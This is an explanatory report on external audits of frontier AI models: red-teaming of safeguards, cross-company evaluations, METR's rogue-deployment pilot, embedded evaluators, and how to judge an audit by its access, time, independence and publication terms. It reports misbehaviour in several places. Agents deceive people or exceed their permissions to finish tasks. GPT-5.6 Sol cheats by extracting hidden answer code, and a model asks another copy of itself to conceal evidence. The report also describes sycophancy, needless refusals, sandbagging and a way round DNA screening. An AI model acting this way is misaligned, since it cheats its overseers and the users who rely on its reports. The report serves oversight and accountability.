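From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, before and after their releases. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also turned off account bans and some other defences so that the institute could test individual parts of the safeguards.

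The two teams met about once a week. The institute would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, others to better enforcement or more classifier training. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

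OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by then, but gives no before-and-after success rates. Repeated rounds are still a better design than a single test, because the institute could see whether each fix worked. It couldn't do this for the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that such testing is of limited use if the evaluator can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company has no obligation to listen.

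### Testing a competitor's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's ordinary API, with some filters outside the models relaxed so that they wouldn't block the tests.

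Much of Anthropic's work was automated. An agent based on Claude played users in unusual situations, another copy of Claude scored the conversations, and staff reviewed some of them by hand. The scores for helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

No model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful tasks when the system prompt encouraged it, usually after a simple, direct request. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models on most of the tests, but it refused needlessly in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, the highest rate. The summary also rates o4-mini highly, but a later passage groups it with the weaker models.

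Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. Anthropic published results showing that its own flagship, Claude Opus 4, was among the most likely to end up encouraging users who seemed delusional.

OpenAI tested Claude models on jailbreaks, made-up facts, scheming and following the order of priority among instructions. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

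A competitor has the skill and an obvious motive to find faults, but it may go easy on a company that is about to publish results about the competitor's own models. Bowman and colleagues advise against precise comparisons, partly because Anthropic knew its own models better. They also couldn't use tests that require a model's private reasoning. The exercise couldn't affect the release of the tested models, which were already public, or of GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the results came out.

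Arrangements like this also depend on goodwill. Mezha reports that earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms.

### Reviewing the developer's methods

Some tests are too expensive or difficult for most outsiders to run. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, so training it to refuse harmful requests offers little protection. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then checked whether it reached the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to do this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods.

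OpenAI first gave the reviewers, including METR (2025), a detailed description of the training data and tasks, transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini, and an early draft of its paper. The reviewers then met with OpenAI's researchers. The process took several weeks.

OpenAI required recommendations to be relevant to catastrophic risk, to concern either additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, and to be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

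METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three other biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a flaw in ProtocolQA could have affected whether OpenAI rated a model as High. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test, reran all the models, and added protocols with deliberate errors to its training data.

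OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference may come from an urgent recommendation for clear criteria for rating a model as High, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them or explain its reasoning. So METR helped improve the measurement but didn't learn what score would have counted as dangerous.

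METR published its account in October 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. METR did remove a comparison between the draft and final versions of OpenAI's paper, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a methodology review can't catch mistakes that arise only when someone runs the tests. METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI's experiments improved, but METR never ran them itself, so readers still have to trust OpenAI's account of the results.

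### Probing as subject experts

Before releasing ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to judge how useful the models would be for biological work. The panel used a helpful-only model, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Each specialist devised a realistic scenario, worked through it from beginning to end, and rated how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

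OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice much closer to doing the work competently. It asked the experts to identify where the model gave useful help with a particular step and where it only summarised. Both system cards included the exercise as part of the evidence for release. OpenAI's later overview mainly describes the method and doesn't give the panel's size, hours or ratings.

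Experts are good at spotting a plausible answer that would fail in a laboratory, but they may misjudge what a novice would gain because they can fill in missing steps without noticing. Their ratings are therefore weaker evidence of uplift than an experiment that compares novices with and without the model.

OpenAI distinguishes the expert panel's work, which assessed what someone could do with the model if it had no safeguards, from red teaming, which tests the safeguards. Both may involve similar people. In the red teaming of ChatGPT Agent, VentureBeat reports, 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Those 16 attacks showed where the safeguards needed work.

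### Assessing four companies at once

All of these exercises covered particular models or products. But AI companies also use models internally, sometimes long before releasing them to the public. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from agents working inside the companies.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) focuses on "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

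METR also ran its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The investigators collected real incidents as well, some of which companies had reported to them privately. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

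The investigators concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They thought the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. They expected this to change within months as capabilities improved, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

Each company received a private report, and METR published a public one in May. Each company decided which of its non-public information the public report could include. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date but had no right to approve it. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

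METR is also unusually open about the compromises it made. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, without the public knowing. Companies could remove or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies.

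These terms matter most to someone who wants to know which company manages the risk best, because the report deliberately omits that comparison. They matter less for the overall conclusion, which covers all four companies and which METR stands by. That conclusion is worrying enough that METR clearly didn't suppress everything the companies would have disliked.

### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In an early example at Anthropic, a METR staff member spent three weeks red teaming some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems, according to METR. An Anthropic employee proposed the collaboration.

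METR and Redwood Research then tried something similar at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

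Both assessments found weaknesses in how the companies monitored their AI agents. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Their findings applied to the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the assessment.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable for a report on security weaknesses, but readers of the public version can do little to check whether the evaluators' overall judgement follows from their findings.

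The same two organisations also investigated the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers initially had two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. According to the account published by Redwood Research, OpenAI gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and the researchers responded by making corrections and editing their report's structure, emphasis and tone. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

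**Accenture at Anthropic.** On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger arrangement with the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. They can also check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

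Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. When they announced the partnership, they were still working out many of the details, and there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

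Accenture already had a large business interest in Anthropic's success. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that the two companies agreed in 2025 to form a group of 30,000 people trained to use Claude, and that in March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

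On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions, which Accenture doesn't meet, was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also discussing embedded work with METR, which would fund its own work.

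On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under an accord with the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised "deep access", which could include source code, training data, saved versions of models and discussions with researchers. The access each assessor gets depends on its task.

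Apollo has the most detailed plan. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- any reasoning behind it would be detectable

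These targets are more useful than a general request to look for problems, because readers can later ask what evidence Apollo found for each.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run and test saved versions of the model. METR may also assess monitoring if it and OpenAI agree on the scope. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and the two plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study what happens inside models during training. Its work looks more like technical assistance than an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

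In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. None of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's promise.

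Assessors' access to employees is a particular concern. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

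Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it. OpenAI can refuse, but Apollo may then disclose the refusal. The researchers who worked at OpenAI in July had no comparable right to disclose redactions.

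### How access has grown

| When | Outsiders and subject | What they saw or will see | What the public got or will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ARC on GPT-4 and Claude | Early versions of the models | A statement by ARC and a passage in OpenAI's system card |
| May–August 2025 | UK AI Security Institute on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes, internal policy, monitors' reasoning | OpenAI's account of the work |
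| June–July 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI on each other's models | Public models with some filters relaxed | Both companies' results |
| July 2025 | CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | OpenAI's account of two vulnerabilities and the fix |
| Summer 2025 | METR on gpt-oss | Draft paper, details of training data, transcripts | METR's account, which OpenAI approved |
| Summer 2025 | Biology experts on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | A helpful-only model | Summaries in system cards |
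| February–March 2026 | METR on four companies | Internal models, their reasoning, company information | A report the companies could redact but not veto |
| July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documentation, some staff | A short summary of a 61-page report |
| From September 2026 | Accenture at Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Reporting terms unsettled at the announcement |
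| From November 2026 | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff | Reports planned, with different limits for each assessor |

In 2023, outsiders could prompt early versions of a model. By 2026, some could read the code around it, talk to the people who built it and examine how it changed during training. This lets them study things that prompting alone would not reveal, such as whether training rewarded bad behaviour.

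Access has grown unevenly. The November agreements gave outsiders much more access than ARC had, but less than Altman had promised two months earlier. Most of the deepest access has been at just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Auditors' access has grown faster than the public's. METR was freer to publish after its four-company pilot than it was a few months later at OpenAI, where it had seen more sensitive material. The same problem arose when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress.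 Readers had to take an important part of the argument on trust, although this time they were trusting METR as well as the developer.

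## How to judge an audit by its terms

Most readers will never see the full version of an outside audit. They can usually find out something about the terms the auditors worked under, though, and those terms limit what the auditors could discover and what they could publish. A reader can check four things before looking at the results:

1. **Access.** Which versions of the model did the auditors test, and what could they see besides its answers?
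2. **Time.** How many working days did they have?
3. **Independence.** Who paid, what else do the auditors get from the company, and who has worked for whom?
4. **Publication.** Could the company block or change the report?

The last step is to ask whether auditors working on those terms could have established each claim in the report. If the auditors don't disclose one of the terms, it is safest to assume the less favourable answer.

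### AEF-1, the evaluators' own checklist

The closest thing to a shared checklist is AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published it in December 2025. According to SecureBio, which helped write it, the main conditions are that evaluators should get enough access and resources, minimise conflicts of interest, and keep control of their methods and analysis. They should also publish enough detail for readers to interpret the results, and withhold only what is dangerous or legitimately confidential.

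Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, so it is more a disclosure than an inspection. It can still help a small organisation negotiate, because asking a developer for standard terms is easier than inventing them each time. Outsiders have trouble checking the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to a set of evaluation projects without access to the contracts, so it had to judge independence from public documents, as most readers of an audit must.

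### What the auditors could see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes several kinds of access and the tests each allows.

| Access | What auditors get | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Fixed test sets, manual attacks, and automated attacks that need only the outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The tests above, plus attacks guided by that information |
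| De facto white-box | The ability to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy it | The tests above, plus attacks that use gradients, interpretability work and fine-tuning |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, the numbers set by training | The same tests, on a copy that the auditors can keep |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Checks of the developer's data and methods, and tests aimed at what the developer missed |

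Gradients show how a small change to the input would change the chance of a particular output. An auditor who has them can steer towards a harmful answer, while a black-box auditor has to rely on trial and error. Fine-tuning, or training the model further, matters most for claims about what a model can't do, because it can bring out a hidden ability, as it did in the auditing game on sandbagging.

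Outside-the-box access is independent of the other four kinds. An auditor could be allowed to read every document about a model's training but not to prompt the model, or could have the weights and know nothing about the training data.

Black-box auditors rely on heuristics because they can't try every input and the outputs give them few clues about where else to look. Casper and colleagues consider black-box methods unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a specific trigger sets off). Deeper access makes the search more efficient, but auditors still need heuristics to decide which harms to search for.

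Black-box auditors also can't tell which part of a product stopped them. When a request fails, the model may have refused it or a filter may have blocked it. If it was the filter, an attacker who gets past it may find that the model itself complies easily. A developer can solve this problem without sharing the weights, as OpenAI did when it turned off some of its defences for the UK AI Security Institute.

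A developer that knows the test questions can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks completely private and checking whether models do noticeably better on the tasks it has shared. It also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular items.

### How much access is enough

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels that evaluators and developers could use as shorthand:

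| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

By this reasoning, GPT-6 Astra, with its Critical rating for cybersecurity, called for at least AL2.

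Charnock and colleagues count access as black-box even when auditors can read the model's written reasoning or prompt a version that never refuses. Such a version can reveal far more about dangerous abilities than the public product can, so a reader should check which exact versions were tested as well as the access level.

Developers have several reasons for limiting access. An auditor who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers will learn how to bypass the classifiers, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A skilled outsider can use even next-word probabilities to work out commercial secrets about the model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, often just before a release.

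Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an auditor opens, escorts and on-site reading rooms. De facto white-box access addresses the fear that weights will be stolen, because auditors never hold a copy.

The hardest concern to address is that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, since they can't forget a training method once they've learned it. METR has worked inside or alongside four competing developers, and banning such arrangements would rule out many of the most experienced auditors. Confidentiality agreements are probably the best available answer, although they also make it easier for a company to keep embarrassing findings private.

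Some resistance has had less to do with security concerns. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Examining inputs and outputs is often the better way to measure performance, but it can't show how a fault got into the model.

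### How long they had

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, but it then got four days. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed this itself and noted that, according to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Four days is a fifth of that, but still more than Apollo's three days with Astra. Other evaluations have had similar deadlines. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, a span of six weekdays. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

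A short window weakens some results more than others. Software can send a fixed set of biology questions in hours, so the short window probably had little effect on SecureBio's figures for how often Astra refused such questions. Four days is much too short to design new tests for an unfamiliar ability, repair the ones that break and run them again. It also leaves little time for an expert to develop a difficult jailbreak, report it and try again after a fix.

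Too little time can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if evaluators can't check whether a faulty test caused a surprising result. More often, the rush benefits the developer, because the report leaves out dangerous abilities that evaluators didn't have time to draw out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that turns down a bad deadline may get no access. SecureBio's choice to accept the deadline and publish it is reasonable, since readers can then discount the result. Publishing the same scores without the dates would have been less useful and possibly misleading.

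### Who pays, and who knows whom

OpenAI offers to compensate all of its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but assessors can still hope that such findings will get them hired again.

Refusing payment doesn't guarantee independence either, because an organisation that studies frontier models may value access to the next one more than a fee. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses its free model access for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and has disclosed that this, along with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

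Personal ties are common too. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

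Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 handles these conflicts badly. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, where the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

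AEF-1 prohibits a developer from controlling its evaluator, but it also doesn't expressly prohibit a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a rival's influence would more likely make an assessor too harsh than too lenient. Still, readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the investment.

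The forum should fix the question about employment, which would be easy to do. Excluding everyone with a tie would be a mistake in such a small field. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise that two American heart associations use when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant commercial tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations their tie affects. An audit team could similarly let a recent employee help run the tests and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

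A disclosure form cannot remove an evaluator's incentive to please a company in the hope of being invited back. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter published on the day of the Accenture announcement, calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering. It also asks companies to embed several organisations at once, which would make it more obvious if one went easy on its host.

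### Who decides what gets published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under one of them, assessors can use their results noncommercially for research and academic publication, as long as they don't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without permission and OpenAI reviews and approves the text in writing first.

The definition of confidential information is very broad, covering the outputs of any version of a model that the public can't use on the planned publication date and anything the assessor learned from using it. An assessor who tests a model shortly before release can therefore avoid this part of the definition by publishing after the release. But OpenAI doesn't normally release the safeguard-free versions that assessors use to measure dangerous abilities, so on this wording those results stay confidential even after the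 product's release. Under another excerpt, most of the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

Another excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential too. Assessors who sign it may need OpenAI's permission to disclose the restrictions they work under, so it is especially useful that OpenAI published some of the wording itself.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Those are good reasons, but the excerpt that gives OpenAI the right of approval doesn't limit that right to them.

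SecureBio lets developers see its reports in advance and point out confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio removes something, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. The forum's open letter adds that redaction should have a time limit.

A redaction made for good reasons can still remove what a reader most needs. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's report on the company's research, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but readers can't check how much of the redacted material it applies to.

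A right to block reports also distorts the overall picture when several organisations test the same model. Suppose that four of them test an unsafe model, and each independently has a 40% chance of missing the fault. The chance that at least one gets a clean result is

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%.

If the company allows only clean reports to be published, the public will see at least one clean report for most unsafe models. A reader who sees one report but knows that four organisations tested the model can ask about the other three. It is therefore worth comparing the testers listed on a system card with the reports they have published.

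### What the AI Assurance Levels add

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Charnock's levels describe only the access the auditors received. Four days of deep access to one part of a company would still provide little assurance about the company as a whole.

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditors rely heavily on information from the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
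- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, which would involve continuous checking, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

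Until AAL-4 is feasible, every audit depends to some extent on the company's honesty. The embedded assessments that began in late 2026 give outsiders much of the access that AAL-2 requires. But each of OpenAI's four assessors covers only part of the company's work, so no single assessor is likely to get the company-wide view that AAL-2 also requires.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat the finding as expired when those conditions change. Few reports do this yet, so readers should at least check that the version tested is the one in use.

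Like AEF-1, the proposal has an interested party behind it. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote auditing, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). METR's rules would forbid such donations.

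### Which claims the terms allow

The terms an audit needs depend on the claim. The table gives a rough guide.

| Claim | Terms that could support it |
|---|---|
| The model can do something harmful | Any access that produces a verified example |
| The model can't do something harmful | A version that doesn't refuse, preferably with fine-tuning, and time to repair and rerun tests |
| The safeguards hold against skilled attackers | The final safeguards, experienced attackers and a realistic budget |
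| Training did not reward the model for misbehaving | Training data, training records and saved versions of the model |
| The company follows its own safety policy | Internal records, staff interviews and freedom to publish breaches |

An unfavourable finding can be credible even when the audit's terms were weak. If an auditor with four days, black-box access and a friend at the company reports a serious fault, and the company approves the report, those limitations hardly count against the finding. A clean result from the same auditor deserves much less weight, because each limitation could help explain why no fault was reported.

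### Worked example: METR on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mainly to find out whether it was capable enough to cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR's report opens with a note on independence, so it is a good one to practise on.

| Term | What METR had | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The final model and a "railfree" version, both through an API, the model's unedited reasoning, and some internal information | Fair |
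| Time | Not stated | Unknown |
| Independence | No funding from AI companies, but free model use and personal ties | Good on money, mixed otherwise |
| Publication | A non-disclosure agreement, with review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal teams | Weak on paper, better in practice |

METR could prompt the model but not examine or retrain it, so its access was black-box. The name "railfree" suggests a version with safeguards removed. METR also received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk and information about internal incidents, which puts its access between AL1 and AL2 on Charnock's scale.

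METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its report before publication only for confidential information and intellectual property. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. That right is a good reason to follow METR's advice not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

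METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half of the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. If METR excludes attempts with cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, so quoting "11.3 hours" as the model's ability overstates METR's finding.

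METR nevertheless believed that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement is informed and probably sound, but METR doesn't report having checked those scores, which came from the company whose model it was evaluating.

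OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour.

That argument has limits. A company that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss subtler misbehaviour, and METR itself warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. The argument also applies only where monitoring is running, which it wasn't in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. METR points out that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

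The strongest reassuring conclusion the terms support is therefore that experienced evaluators, using black-box access and some evidence from OpenAI, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The evidence that the model cheats is stronger, because METR saw it cheat and OpenAI had no reason to want that published. METR notes, however, that the rate of cheating might change with different instructions. The evaluation fits the description of AAL-1 and does not support a general claim that the model is safe.

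METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't cover biology. METR thought the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version close to the released one scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. The railfree version also identified a way to evade some of the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders, although SecureBio thought it would be inconvenient to carry out. Someone who read only METR's report could easily have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not a significant advance.

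## Voluntary promises and legal duties

Almost every outside test described so far took place because a company agreed to it. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a developer to let outsiders examine a frontier model. A developer can turn an evaluator away, pick a different one, or allow the tests and withhold the records that would explain the results.

A House member acting alone can't compel a company to hand over documents, so a request from one has no more legal force than a request from METR. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release logs from the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. OpenAI replied on 31 August but didn't provide the logs, and instead pointed to its own presentation and blog post and to the investigation by METR and Redwood. Casar called this insufficient in a second letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

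### What companies have promised since 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, promised the White House that independent experts would help red team their major new models. The companies could still choose the experts and decide how much time they had for testing and what they could publish.

A promise like the one made in 2023 is easy to keep. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude would probably have satisfied it, but METR explains in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that this work should not be called an audit. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect the release.

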